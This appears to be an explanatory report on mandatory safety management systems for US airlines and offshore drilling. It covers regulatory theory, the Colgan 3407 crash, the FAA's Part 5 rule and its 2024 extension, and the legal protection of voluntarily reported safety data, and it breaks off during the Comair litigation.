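# Legally Required Safety Management Systems in Aviation and Offshore Drilling: Rules, Audits and Measured Effects

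## What is a safety management system, and what changes when the law requires one?

A safety management system (SMS) is a company's formal process for looking for hazards in its operations, judging the risk each one poses, putting controls in place and checking whether those controls work. US law has required offshore oil and gas operators to have one since 2011 and airlines since 2018. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the airline rule. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) enforces the offshore rule, where the system is called a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS).

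When the law requires a safety management system, a government official has to decide whether a company really has one. This gives the company a reason to produce whatever the official will accept, whereas a company that builds a system by choice has to satisfy only itself.

### Four components and one cycle

The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), the rule that binds US airlines, divides an SMS into four components. In its safety policy, the airline sets its safety objectives and names one accountable executive, who is responsible for safety performance. In safety risk management, staff analyse how an operation works, identify hazards, estimate the risk and decide whether the company can accept it. If it cannot, they design a control. In safety assurance, managers monitor and audit operations, investigate incidents,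 take confidential reports from employees and check whether the controls worked as expected. Safety promotion means training employees and telling them the results of the analyses.

SEMS divides much the same work into 17 elements. Both systems follow the cycle managers call plan, do, check, act, which the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* treats as typical of rules that require management systems (the Academies advise the US government on science and engineering). An offshore operator analyses a platform's hazards (plan), works under written procedures (do), has auditors examine the system (check) and corrects the deficiencies they report (act). At an airline, risk management is the planning step and safety assurance is the checking step.

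Both rules grew out of older standards. In March 2006 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, adopted a standard calling for member states to require every air carrier to have an SMS. The oil industry's standard came earlier and was voluntary. In 1990 the Marine Board of the National Research Council concluded that detailed federal rules had given offshore operators a "compliance mentality", in which passing inspections replaced looking for danger. In response, the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, worked with the offshore regulator and published Recommended Practice 75 in May 1993. According to BSEE, the bureau promoted the practice through meetings, workshops and notices until a rule of October 2010 made it compulsory.

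### An illustrative case

In this invented example, an airline's analysts find that 48 of 1,200 approaches to one airport over three months were unstable, or 4%, compared with 1% across the rest of the network. An approach is unstable when the aircraft, in roughly its last thousand feet above the runway, is too fast, too high, off its path or not yet set up to land. The analysts fear that an aircraft will run off the end of the runway.

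The airline scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Under its manual, likelihood is 3 if more than 2% of approaches are unstable, and 2 if between 0.5% and 2% are. A runway overrun has a severity of 4. The likelihood here is 3, so the score is 12, which exceeds the company's maximum acceptable score of 8.

Pilots explain that air traffic controllers keep arriving aircraft high until late, which leaves crews with a steep descent. The airline agrees with the controllers on an earlier descent and tells crews to break off any approach that is still unstable at 1,000 feet. Before the change takes effect, the airline also sets a target of no more than 2% of approaches unstable over the next six months.

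| Period | Approaches | Unstable | Share | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | 1,200 | 48 | 4.0% | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Six months after the first control | 2,400 | 60 | 2.5% | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Six months after the revised control | 2,400 | 31 | 1.3% | 2 × 4 = 8 |

A fall from 4% to 2.5% would seldom happen by chance with these numbers, so the first control probably helped, but it did not meet the target. Analysts then notice that most of the remaining cases occur at night, when controllers follow a different procedure. The airline extends the agreement to night arrivals, and the share drops to 1.3%.

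The airline wrote its own risk scale. If its manual had given a runway overrun a severity of 2, the first score would have been 6, and the airline would have completed the risk assessment without calling the controllers. The FAA lets each carrier decide whether a risk is acceptable. No aircraft overran the runway before or after the change, so the figures show only a decrease in unstable approaches. Any fall in accident risk is inferred from that decrease.

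### Three kinds of rule

A regulator worried about that airport could act in several ways. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), the starting point for the academic literature on management-based rules, sorts the options by the stage of a firm's activity at which government steps in. A prescriptive rule, which the paper calls "technology-based", governs what the firm does, for example by requiring a specific warning device in the cockpit. A performance-based rule governs the result, such as keeping unstable approaches below 1%. A management-based rule governs the planning, by requiring the firm to run a process that finds and deals with such problems.

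The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) describes examples of all three in pipeline law. US operators must install cathodic protection, a low-voltage current that keeps steel pipe from corroding, because engineers understand corrosion well and the remedy works under a wide range of conditions. To prevent bursts, the regulator provides a formula for the maximum safe pressure, and designers may choose any combination of steel and wall thickness that satisfies it. The risk of excavation damage depends on who is digging near the pipe, so each operator must also write a damage prevention programme for its own surroundings.

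BSEE describes SEMS as "performance-based", but the National Academies consider that label wrong for rules that require management systems, because such rules set no result for the firm to reach. The distinction affects enforcement, because a bad enough outcome is itself a violation of a true performance standard, whereas under a management-based rule the regulator has to show that something was wrong with the process.

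Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for a management-based rule is strongest when government cannot cheaply measure the outcome, which rules out a performance target, and when firms differ so much or change so fast that no single device suits them all. Both conditions seem to hold in aviation and offshore drilling. Major accidents are too rare to serve as a yearly target. Airlines vary widely in size, and of the 90 that the FAA counted under its rule in January 2012, a third had ten or fewer airplanes and a tenth had more than 270. Offshore, BSEE had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities when the National Academies reported in 2018, and the deepwater facilities were far more complex than the rest. The people who run a platform know things about its crew and equipment that no visiting inspector will learn, and a management-based rule makes them responsible for looking for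 hazards.

Government could instead make companies pay after an accident, as the Oil Pollution Act does for spills. But the National Academies point out that firms may discount a penalty that they never expect to face or that bankruptcy would cap. Payment after a catastrophe also comes too late to prevent the harm. US offshore regulation therefore combines the approaches, adding SEMS to a large body of prescriptive rules.

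Some firms don't want the freedom to design their own safety management system. When the US pipeline regulator extended its management-based rule to local gas distribution, many small utilities complained that they lacked the engineers to do so and would have preferred plain instructions. The agency eventually worked with small operators on a computer program to help them write their plans.

### How a firm can comply on paper

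Knowing about a hazard does not give a firm a reason to act on it. Coglianese and Lazer model the problem as two decisions. The firm first decides whether to plan, which costs C. Planning reveals M, the firm's own net gain or loss from carrying out the plan, and the firm then decides whether to do so. The government can set one expected penalty for not planning and another for planning but not carrying out the plan.

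If the firm expects M to exceed C, and M does turn out positive, it will plan and act without a rule. If the firm expects planning to be a waste but M would be positive, requiring it to plan is enough. Massachusetts applied this reasoning in a law that requires companies to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to carry out the plan. About 80% of surveyed facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Coglianese and Lazer think that most often neither planning nor carrying out the plan is worthwhile for the firm, so government has to enforce both.

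Enforcing only the follow-through on plans, and not the planning itself, can discourage firms from planning. A firm with a 10% chance that planning will uncover a $1 million saving expects to gain $100,000 from planning. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a problem that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix, the firm expects to lose $100,000 and does better not to plan.

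A firm that the law requires to look for hazards can still write a plan around those that are cheap to control and leave out those an inspector would be unlikely to spot. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that the hazards only the firm has the expertise to find may well be the ones it can most easily hide.

Early experience with management-based food safety rules in the United States partly supports this. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors once a year, but the production line under inspection was idle during about half of those visits, so inspectors could review only the paperwork. Three years into the programme, most processors still had plans that did not meet the rule's requirements. Meat and poultry plants did no better, even though government inspectors were on site continuously. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 of these plants in depth in 2000–01 and found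 significant violations at 44, including incomplete hazard analyses at 42. The on-site inspectors could tell whether a plant was following its plan but lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself.

The prevalence of *Salmonella* in the department's meat samples still fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, after the rule took effect. This before-and-after comparison does not control for other causes, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a rule with poor compliance has no effect. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, by Coglianese and Nash, cautiously concludes that the same approach can bring gains in environmental law, though probably not large or reliable enough for the law to rely mainly on it.

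More detailed requirements make it easier for a regulator to recognise a plan that lacks substance, but each added detail removes some of the flexibility that justified the approach. According to the National Academies, the US pipeline regulator has been adding detail to its rules, while the British and Norwegian offshore regulators have held back out of concern that too much direction would weaken operators' own commitment to safety. The British and Norwegian regulators review each operator's plan before work begins, which requires a large expert staff.

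### Inspections, audits and what to count

A regulator needs audits as well as inspections to tell whether a company's safety management system works in practice. The National Academies' *Role of the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement* defines an inspection as measuring or testing an object or activity and comparing the result with a fixed minimum. An inspector might check, for example, that a valve is present and closes. BSEE's inspectors can visit several facilities in a day with a checklist, and they make more than 20,000 inspections a year. Auditors examine the management system itself, interviewing people, reading records and visiting a sample of sites to judge whether the company finds and corrects its hazards. Canada's pipeline regulator told the National Academies that, with the staff it had, auditing a single operator's management systems could take nearly a year.

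In the airline example, an inspector could confirm in minutes that crews have the new 1,000-foot instruction. An auditor would ask who chose a severity of 4 and why nobody had separated night arrivals from day arrivals at the start. Checking only that a risk assessment is on file is little more than a paperwork inspection.

Regulators also want numbers, which safety specialists divide into lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator counts harm that has happened, such as deaths, wrecked aircraft or barrels of oil spilled. A leading indicator tracks conditions that come before harm, such as unstable approaches, overdue maintenance or overdue corrective actions. Specialists disagree about how to classify near misses, which are events that could have ended in harm but did not.

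Lagging indicators are hard to dispute, but they are very slow to reveal change when the events they count are rare. An operation that has one major accident every ten years on average, with the accidents independent of one another, has about a 61% chance of getting through any given five years without one. Halving the risk raises that chance only to about 78%, so five years without a major accident are weak evidence that anything has improved.

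Leading indicators respond within months, as the airline's did, but someone has to show that they are linked to the disaster in question. The National Academies expect near-miss data to help regulators follow the effects of their rules, but doubt that these data correlate closely enough with major accidents to become enforceable targets. They also warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a regulator bases its requirements on whatever is easiest to measure.

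Process safety means preventing rare major events such as blowouts and explosions, and it is harder to measure than injuries at work. US regulators used the term in a 1992 rule for plants that handle dangerous chemicals, part of the response to the 1984 accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. A company can reduce everyday injuries, such as falls and crushed fingers, with better gloves and handrails without changing the condition of its wells. The National Academies caution that success against foreseeable workplace harm offshore may have little discernible effect on the factors that lead to explosions, fires and capsizings. The risk of a blowout can fall, stay level or rise while the injury rate falls. Similarly, an airline can learn almost nothing about the chance of a runway overrun by counting baggage handlers' strained backs.

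## How did the Colgan Air crash lead to the airline rule, and what does the rule require?

On the night of 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground. Colgan, a regional airline, was operating the flight from Newark for Continental Airlines as Continental Connection flight 3407. Less than eighteen months later, Congress ordered the FAA to require an SMS of every airline in the country. The FAA had begun work on such a rule before the crash but was behind schedule, so the crash had more to do with the deadline than with the idea of requiring an SMS.

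### The accident

In *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. Ice had built up on the aircraft, a Bombardier Q400, but the investigators concluded that it barely affected how the aircraft flew. Below 10,000 feet, where the "sterile cockpit" rule allows pilots to talk only about the flight, the captain and first officer chatted about the first officer's inexperience with icing and about when co-pilots at the company hoped to become captains.

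At 2,300 feet the captain reduced engine power almost to idle to slow down for landing, and the crew lowered the landing gear. The speed fell from about 180 knots to 131 in less than half a minute. Neither pilot reacted to the warnings on the airspeed display. Then the stick shaker activated. This device vibrates the control column when the wing is close to a stall, in which air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and lift drops sharply.

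The standard response to a stall warning is to lower the nose and add power. The captain added power but pulled the column back, which stalled the wing. The aircraft rolled 45 degrees to the left and then 105 degrees to the right. An automatic device pushed the nose down three times, and the captain pulled against it. The first officer retracted the flaps, contrary to company procedure. The aircraft hit the house about 27 seconds after the first warning.

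The Q400 has a switch for icing conditions that raises the speed at which the stick shaker activates. The crew's planned landing speed of 118 knots did not match the switch's position, so the warning came early, 13 knots above that speed. Colgan's procedures did not specifically require pilots to check that the two matched.

The NTSB named the captain's response to the stick shaker as the probable cause. It listed four contributing factors: the crew did not monitor their airspeed, they broke the sterile cockpit rule, the captain managed the flight poorly, and Colgan had inadequate procedures for choosing and managing airspeed in icing. Only the last was the company's failing. The investigators also criticised Colgan and the FAA over training, fatigue and oversight, but did not list these as causes.

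### Training, fatigue and oversight

The captain had failed three flight tests for certificates before Colgan hired him in 2005, but he disclosed only one failure on his application. He failed two more checks at Colgan, in 2006 and 2007. Failures are common (more than a quarter of applicants for a first commercial certificate failed in 2008), and his later results were better. A Colgan examiner rated him "well above average" in the Q400 simulator a few months before the crash. But each time he failed, the company retrained him on the items he had failed and took no further action. It had no programme for pilots with recurring weaknesses, and it destroyed its detailed paper training records after entering a summary in a computer system. The NTSB found that the electronic records lacked the detail needed to see the trend.

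Stall training across the industry was also too limited. Pilots practised recovering as a stall approached, when they expected it, but did not practise recovering from a surprise stall or a full one.

Both pilots had slept badly. The captain apparently spent the night before the flight in Colgan's crew room at Newark, where he logged into a company computer at 3.10 am. The first officer had commuted overnight from Seattle on two cargo flights, sleeping about three and a half hours in the air and perhaps another five and a half in the crew room. Company policy forbade sleeping there overnight. The NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but that nobody could determine how much it had contributed, since rested pilots make the same errors.

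Colgan had been growing quickly. In the year to February 2008, it introduced the Q400, hired about 200 pilots and opened its Newark base. The 15 new aircraft and their pilots made the company about 30% larger. The FAA did not enlarge its team supervising the airline, and the principal inspector trained on the Q400 at the same time as the first Colgan pilots. FAA records showed no deficiencies directly related to the crash, but the investigators concluded that the agency's standards did not ensure that a fast-growing airline would control the risks of its growth.

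### What an SMS could have caught

Colgan already had many parts of an SMS. It had a vice president for safety, a quarterly safety council chaired by the company president, and an anonymous hotline. Since 2005 it had run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees voluntarily report safety problems with limited risk of punishment. In 2008 trained observers began riding in its cockpits. The company was planning a full SMS.

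These programmes had given managers no sign of the problems that led to the crash. Employees filed about 25 ASAP reports a month, but none before the accident concerned a stall warning. The flight safety manager could not recall any reports from the previous year about idle talk in the cockpit, and he said the observers had found "really nothing". Nobody had called the hotline. Pilots have little reason to report their own idle talk, and even less to talk idly in front of an observer, so an SMS that relied on these sources would probably have missed it too.

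A safety management system would have been more likely to catch the mismatched speed settings. The rule the FAA later wrote requires an airline to assess the risks of a new type of aircraft before flying it, and a careful analysis of how crews set speeds in the Q400 could have led to a cross-check. Data from routine flights could also have helped. In March 2009, a month after the crash, another Colgan crew triggered the stick shaker while descending into Burlington, Vermont, with a company examiner on board. The NTSB thought that such incidents might be more common than anyone realised and that a flight-data programme could count them.

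Such a programme, called flight operational quality assurance, downloads data from aircraft recorders and searches them for deviations. The FAA had approved Colgan's plan for one in October 2008, but the airline had not started running it by the time of the crash. The investigators asked the FAA to make these programmes compulsory, but the FAA declined in its 2015 rule because many older aircraft would need extensive modification and many small airlines could not afford it. Airlines can therefore comply with the rule without running such a programme, although it was the tool most likely to have exposed this hazard.

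An SMS might also have caught the gaps in the training records. In 2007, outside auditors had criticised Colgan's internal evaluation programme, its system for auditing itself. The NTSB judged that a sound programme would probably have prevented the problems with the records, and the SMS rule now requires much of the same auditing.

It is harder to judge whether an SMS would have reduced pilot fatigue. Colgan's managers knew that pilots commuted to Newark and had told them not to sleep in the crew room. An SMS would have required the company to assess the danger, but would also have let it decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. One vice president told investigators that Colgan "can't make someone have a crash pad", meaning a shared flat near the base. A manager with that view could have filed a risk assessment and still left pilots to arrange their own place to sleep.

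The captain's pull on the control column is the least likely of these failures to have shown up in advance. The investigators considered it inconsistent with his training and attributed it to startle and confusion. Better tracking of his test results might have led to extra training, but nobody can know whether that would have changed his reaction.

### From the accident to the 2015 rule

Three efforts to bring SMS to US airlines were under way before the crash. The first was the international standard of March 2006. The second was a voluntary pilot project, which the FAA began in 2007 so that airlines and inspectors could try out the system. The third was a recommendation from the NTSB, which asked the FAA in January 2007, after an accident at Pinnacle Airlines, to require every airline to have an SMS. The FAA replied that April that it had started writing a rule and would meet the international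 deadline of 1 January 2009. It missed that deadline, and Colgan 3407 crashed six weeks later.

The NTSB made 25 new recommendations after the Colgan crash, on subjects including stall training, fatigue, records and flight data. None was for an SMS, although the 2007 recommendation for one was still open. The crash therefore led to the SMS rule mainly through Congress, where victims' relatives lobbied for a broad law on airline safety and pilot qualifications.

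The crash led to the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010, which became law on 1 August. Section 215 directed the FAA to propose an SMS rule within 90 days and issue the final version by 30 July 2012. Another provision, the Act's best known, led the FAA to require most new airline co-pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, with lower minimums for some military and college-trained pilots. That requirement fits the accident less closely than its history suggests. The captain had only 618 hours when Colgan hired him, but he had 3,379 by the night of the crash, and the first officer said on the cockpit recording that she had flown 1,600 hours around Phoenix alone.

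The FAA published its SMS proposal on 5 November 2010, about a week late, and received 69 sets of comments. It published the final rule on 8 January 2015, almost two and a half years after the deadline.

By then most airlines had already begun. In January 2012, 72 of about 90 carriers were taking part in the pilot project, and the FAA had validated the implementation plans of 17 of them. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *FAA Final Rule Requires Safety Management System for Airlines* (2015) quotes the head of the airlines' trade association as saying that its members had adopted the approach "long before it became a rule". He had an interest in saying so, but the participation figures partly support him. However, not all the airlines in the pilot project were volunteers in the ordinary sense, because from August 2010 they knew that a legal requirement was coming.

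### What Part 5 requires

The rule, Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, applies to airlines that operate under Part 121, which covers scheduled and large-aircraft services. Each airline had to submit an implementation plan by 9 September 2015 and get FAA approval for it by 9 March 2016. The plan could include programmes the airline already ran.

The rule took effect on 9 March 2015 and gave airlines three years to put the whole system in place. The FAA gave the deadline as 9 March 2018 in the companion section on airline certificates, but as 8 January 2018 in Part 5 itself. A company that applied to become an airline after the rule took effect had to show that it had an SMS before it could be certified.

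The FAA approves the implementation plan but only "accepts" the SMS itself. If the SMS required approval, an airline would have to wait for an official each time it changed the system, and the FAA wanted airlines to be free to adjust it as their operations changed.

The accountable executive, who is responsible for safety performance, must also have final authority over the airline's operations and control its money and staff. That person signs the safety policy, reviews safety performance regularly and directs the correction of any shortfall. Other managers can run the system from day to day, but they must report to the executive. Airline associations asked the FAA to give responsibility for implementation to a safety manager instead. The FAA refused because it wanted the person who controls the budget to be directly involved. The airline must also state which levels of management may accept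 a risk, so an auditor can find out who was allowed to decide that a hazard needed no further action.

**Risk assessment.** Four events oblige an airline to carry out a risk assessment:

- it introduces a new system, such as a new type of aircraft
- it revises an existing system
- it develops an operating procedure
- its own monitoring finds a new hazard or a control that does not work

Staff must describe the system's purpose, surroundings, procedures, people and equipment, and use that description to look for hazards. Before they introduce a control, they must judge whether the risk will be acceptable with it in place. The airline sets its own risk scale and its own limit for acceptable risk.

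**Monitoring.** The airline must monitor its operations, watch for changes in their surroundings, evaluate the SMS and investigate possible breaches of the rules. The executive takes part in reviews of the results. The FAA's proposal had called for "continuous" and "periodic" monitoring, but the agency deleted those words after manufacturers complained that they were vague and might require monitoring around the clock. The final rule sets no frequency, so an inspector has little basis for objecting if an airline audits too rarely.

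The rule requires airlines to give employees a confidential way to report hazards and suggest improvements. The unions for pilots and flight attendants, the Regional Airline Association and Southwest Airlines wanted the FAA to forbid airlines from punishing people for what they reported. The FAA did not add this ban, but told airlines to define what behaviour they would discipline, such as wilful disregard of procedures. The confidentiality requirement is separate from legal protection of the reports against disclosure.

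**Training and records.** The airline must train the executive, managers and other employees, and explain to staff why it has taken safety actions or changed procedures. It must keep risk assessment results for as long as the control remains relevant, monitoring results for at least five years, training records for as long as the person works there, and safety communications for two years. Auditors can examine these records, but keeping them is also the easiest part of the rule to satisfy without improving anything.

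### What the industry disputed

The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which speaks for small firms within the federal government, argued that a full SMS would burden small airlines for little benefit. An SMS helps partly by making separate departments share information, and a small airline may not have separate departments. The office wanted to limit the rule to managing incidents, making strategic decisions and notifying the FAA of incidents. The FAA replied that this would cover only part of one of the four components and would leave airlines reacting to events after they happened.

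About 60 of the 90 airlines counted as small, with fewer than 1,500 employees each, so exempting them would have excluded most airlines from the rule, though a much smaller share of passengers. The FAA instead added a sentence requiring each SMS to suit the airline's size, scope and complexity. A small carrier might have a director of safety as its only support staff, hold committee meetings only when needed, and keep its data in a spreadsheet. The agency also offered free software. Colgan's history supports the decision not to exempt small carriers, since the FAA's Q400 inspector described it as a "mom and pop" airline that was outgrowing its old ways of working.

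The definition of "hazard" drew 13 comments. Twelve of the commenters feared that the proposed wording would extend to workplace injuries and pollution, while the University of Southern California wanted it to include matters such as finance and human resources. The FAA sided with the twelve and defined a hazard as a "condition that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an aircraft accident", where an accident means death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The narrower wording keeps slips on the office stairs out of an airline's SMS, but it still covers personnel issues that could foreseeably contribute to a crash, such as pilots sleeping in a crew room.

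Contractors were a harder problem, because airlines buy services such as fuelling, de-icing and pilot training from them. The pilots' union wanted a formal channel for contractors' employees to report hazards to the airline. Parts suppliers feared that sharing data with an airline would bring them under FAA supervision, and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association thought the FAA had greatly underestimated the effect on firms outside the rule. The FAA decided that airlines need not require their contractors to have an SMS. Airlines may get data from contractors and write SMS terms into contracts, but they remain responsible for complying with the rule. A new or changed contract is one of the events that require a risk assessment, so the rule still covers contracted work.

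Commenters disagreed about what kind of rule it was. Two parts-industry groups called it process-based, while Bombardier and the main manufacturers' associations called it performance-based. They all wanted to avoid a prescriptive rule, but they also worried that inspectors would disagree about what was good enough. The FAA answered that the rule specifies a basic set of processes and leaves the methods to each airline. It added that a purely performance-based rule would depart from the international standard and could make it harder for US airlines to fly to countries that enforce that standard.

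That answer makes Part 5 one of the management-based rules that Coglianese and Lazer describe. It does not resolve the worry about inspectors. When several groups asked what level of safety would be acceptable, the FAA referred them to the minimums in its existing regulations. The agency promised only to use its discretion in enforcement, based on the facts of each case.

### The 2024 extension

Part 5 covered only airlines for its first nine years. In April 2024 the FAA extended it to charter and commuter operators, commercial air tours and the main aircraft manufacturers. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) covers companies that hold both the design and production approvals for the same aircraft, engine or propeller, companies that build such products under licence, and companies that license their designs to others. It does not cover firms that make only parts.

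The rule took effect on 28 May 2024. The FAA gave existing charter and air-tour operators 36 months to comply, until 28 May 2027, instead of the 24 months it had proposed. They will send the agency a declaration of compliance but do not need the agency to accept their SMS. Certain single-pilot operators are exempt from some requirements.

The FAA also widened the definition of "hazard" for both airlines and the newly covered companies. The definition now includes objects as well as conditions, and incidents as well as accidents. The FAA had also proposed replacing "could foreseeably" with "potential to", which would have required companies to consider less predictable dangers, but it dropped that change. Existing airlines had to revise their systems to match the new text, but no longer needed the FAA to accept the revisions.

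### Boeing's existing system

Two later crashes led the FAA to extend the rule to manufacturers. Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The FAA acted partly on the recommendations of an international group of regulators who reviewed the aircraft's certification. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the agency to make companies that both design and build aircraft have an SMS.

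By then, Boeing had voluntarily started an SMS. The same Act created an expert panel to examine the company's safety culture. In February 2024, the panel reported that Boeing's written procedures followed the international and FAA frameworks. But it found that the procedures and training were complicated and kept changing, and that many employees did not understand their own part in the system. It also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture.

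On 5 January 2024, a few weeks before the panel reported, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Boeing workers had opened the plug during repairs at the factory and closed it without refitting the four bolts that held it in place. They had not recorded the removal. In its 2025 report, the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers the training, guidance and supervision they needed to follow the company's process for removing parts. It also judged Boeing's voluntary SMS inadequate and found that it had not identified and reduced risks in advance. The FAA had not been formally overseeing that SMS, because Part 5 did not yet apply to manufacturers.

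## How is reported safety data protected by law, and does the protection work?

A safety management system can only deal with hazards that someone records, and often the only person who knows about a mistake is the one who made it. If a pilot reports descending through the wrong altitude, the airline could use the report to discipline the pilot, and the FAA could use it to take action against the pilot's licence. A journalist could ask the FAA for its copy, and lawyers for crash victims could use the report to argue that the airline knew of a danger.

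No single provision of US law protects against all of these. The main protections are ASAP, a rule on flight-recorder data, part 193 of the aviation regulations, and section 44735 of title 49 of the U.S. Code.

| Protection | Discipline by the airline | FAA enforcement | Public-records requests | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | Bars use of the report itself | Rules it out or limits it to a warning | Relies on part 193 and section 44735 | Little |
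| Flight-data rule | Leaves it to airline and union | Rules it out, except for criminal or deliberate acts | Relies on part 193 and section 44735 | None |
| Part 193 | None | None | Strong, with exceptions | None |
| Section 44735 | None | None | Strong | None |

### Limits on punishment

To set up an ASAP, the airline, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement, and a representative of each sits on a committee that reviews the reports. *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), an audit by the Department of Transportation's independent Office of Inspector General, describes the protection for reports the committee accepts. If the report is the only evidence of the event, the FAA takes no action and the airline may not use the report for discipline. If other evidence exists, the FAA issues a warning notice or a letter of correction. The airline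 may then order extra training, but it still may not punish the employee on the basis of the report.

The committee rejects reports of criminal activity or "intentional disregard for safety". The FAA did not define that phrase, but gave two examples. One was a co-pilot who claimed to have completed an inspection but had not checked the top of the wing for ice. The other was a mechanic who knowingly used an unauthorised lubricant to avoid a delay.

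In January 2006 a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, died while looking for an oil leak on an engine that two pilots were running. Within 24 hours the pilots asked for the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) to cover the accident, and the program's committee agreed. The FAA's representative on the committee had once flown for the pilots' airline. The pilots received letters of warning, and FAA investigators recommended a $55,000 penalty against the company.

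The Inspector General wanted the FAA to exclude accidents from the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) because federal investigators already examine them. The FAA refused, arguing that employees might be more candid in an ASAP report than in an interview with investigators. The Inspector General replied that aviation professionals would understand their duty to be candid with a federal investigator. That is a weak answer, because ASAP is based on the assumption that fear of punishment keeps people from reporting what they should.

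Many pilots thought ASAP protected them too little. Delta's pilots left the programme in December 2006, and pilots at American, US Airways and Comair later did the same. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, all four groups left because they disagreed with their airlines over what the airlines could do to people who had filed reports. Many pilots saw an extra flight test or simulator session as punishment. American and its union could not agree on whether the airline could discipline a pilot over an event it had also learned about from another source.

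Some people made the opposite mistake of thinking ASAP was an amnesty. In the FAA's annual reviews, 50% of respondents reported this perception in 2005, 16% in 2006 and 25% in 2007. The 2006 review had only 12 participants, so these percentages do not show a trend.

Flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) uses flight recorder data, so it does not depend on people reporting their own errors. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 13.401, bars the FAA from using data from an approved FOQA programme in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines and unions agree on how managers may use the data.

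FOQA can show how often a problem occurs, while a pilot's ASAP report can explain why. Fewer airlines have FOQA than ASAP. *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011), an FAA report to Congress, counted 62 of 94 Part 121 carriers with ASAP and 33 with FOQA. Colgan, American, Delta, US Airways and Comair had both by then, although the list does not show whether pilots at the last four had rejoined ASAP.

### Keeping data from the public

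Because anyone may request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, airlines with flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) programs refused to let the FAA take data off their premises, as the FAA explained when it proposed part 193. Congress had addressed this problem in 1996 with a section of the U.S. Code, *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, which bars the FAA from disclosing voluntarily provided safety information if the agency finds, among other things, that disclosure would discourage people from providing more.

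Part 193 puts that law into practice. Under its exceptions, the FAA may disclose the information to correct an unsafe condition, assist a criminal investigation or obey a court order, according to *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

Section 44735, which Congress passed in February 2012, explicitly bars the FAA from releasing several types of safety information to the public, including ASAP, FOQA and SMS data. The ban does not cover data that no longer identifies the people or companies involved.

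The FAA explained the limits of this protection when it issued the airline rule in 2015. Section 44735 does not cover records that an airline must keep to show compliance with other rules, such as crew training and maintenance records. It restricted only the FAA, so it did not protect the same information if an airline gave it to another agency. It also did not guarantee protection in a civil lawsuit, although the airline could ask the court for any protection local rules allowed.

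Sixteen companies and associations warned the FAA that they would share less data with it if the data were not protected from public-records requests. JetBlue wanted the agency to issue an order giving SMS data the same part 193 protection as ASAP and FOQA data. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, opposed any new secrecy because it could make evidence for lawsuits harder to obtain.

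*The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation* argues that important facts about crashes often first emerge in lawsuits rather than in the NTSB's public investigation. Teich, one of the lawyers who wrote the article, has an interest in the question because he helped win a $7.1 million verdict against Comair. But the airlines also had an interest in keeping records of known hazards away from juries.

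### Lawsuits

Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A company can refuse if it has a privilege, a legal right to withhold evidence. Congress has not created a privilege for ASAP reports, so airlines have asked judges to create one.

American Airlines partly succeeded in protecting its safety reports in court. After one of its aircraft crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people, the plaintiffs sought 23 documents from ASAP, a safety reporting program that the airline, its pilots' union and the FAA had started in 1994. Judge Marcus first rejected a "self-critical analysis" privilege, which some courts allow for a company's internal reviews, because American shared ASAP reports with the union and the FAA (*In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995*, 1997).

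Marcus then created a limited privilege specifically for ASAP. He reasoned that pilots might stop writing reports if they expected lawyers to read them, which would leave plaintiffs with little to gain from access. He doubted that removing pilots' names would solve the problem.

The plaintiffs objected that an airline could put every warning into ASAP and so prevent them from proving that it knew of a danger. Marcus thought serious errors would usually leave other records, but he conceded that older ASAP reports might show that American knew of hazards around Cali. The plaintiffs could still obtain a document if they showed a specific need for it and could not get the information elsewhere. He admitted that this would be hard to show without seeing the document.

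Later judges did not follow him. In August 2006 a Comair crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and the crash killed 49 people. Lawyers for the families asked for Comair's ASAP records to find out whether managers had known of unsafe conditions that they could have corrected (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). Comair argued that without a privilege, ASAP would "wither and die". The FAA, Southwest Airlines and a national pilots' union filed briefs supporting Comair (Claims Journal, *Aviation Officials Say Kentucky Ruling Could Jeopardize Safety Reporting*, 2008).

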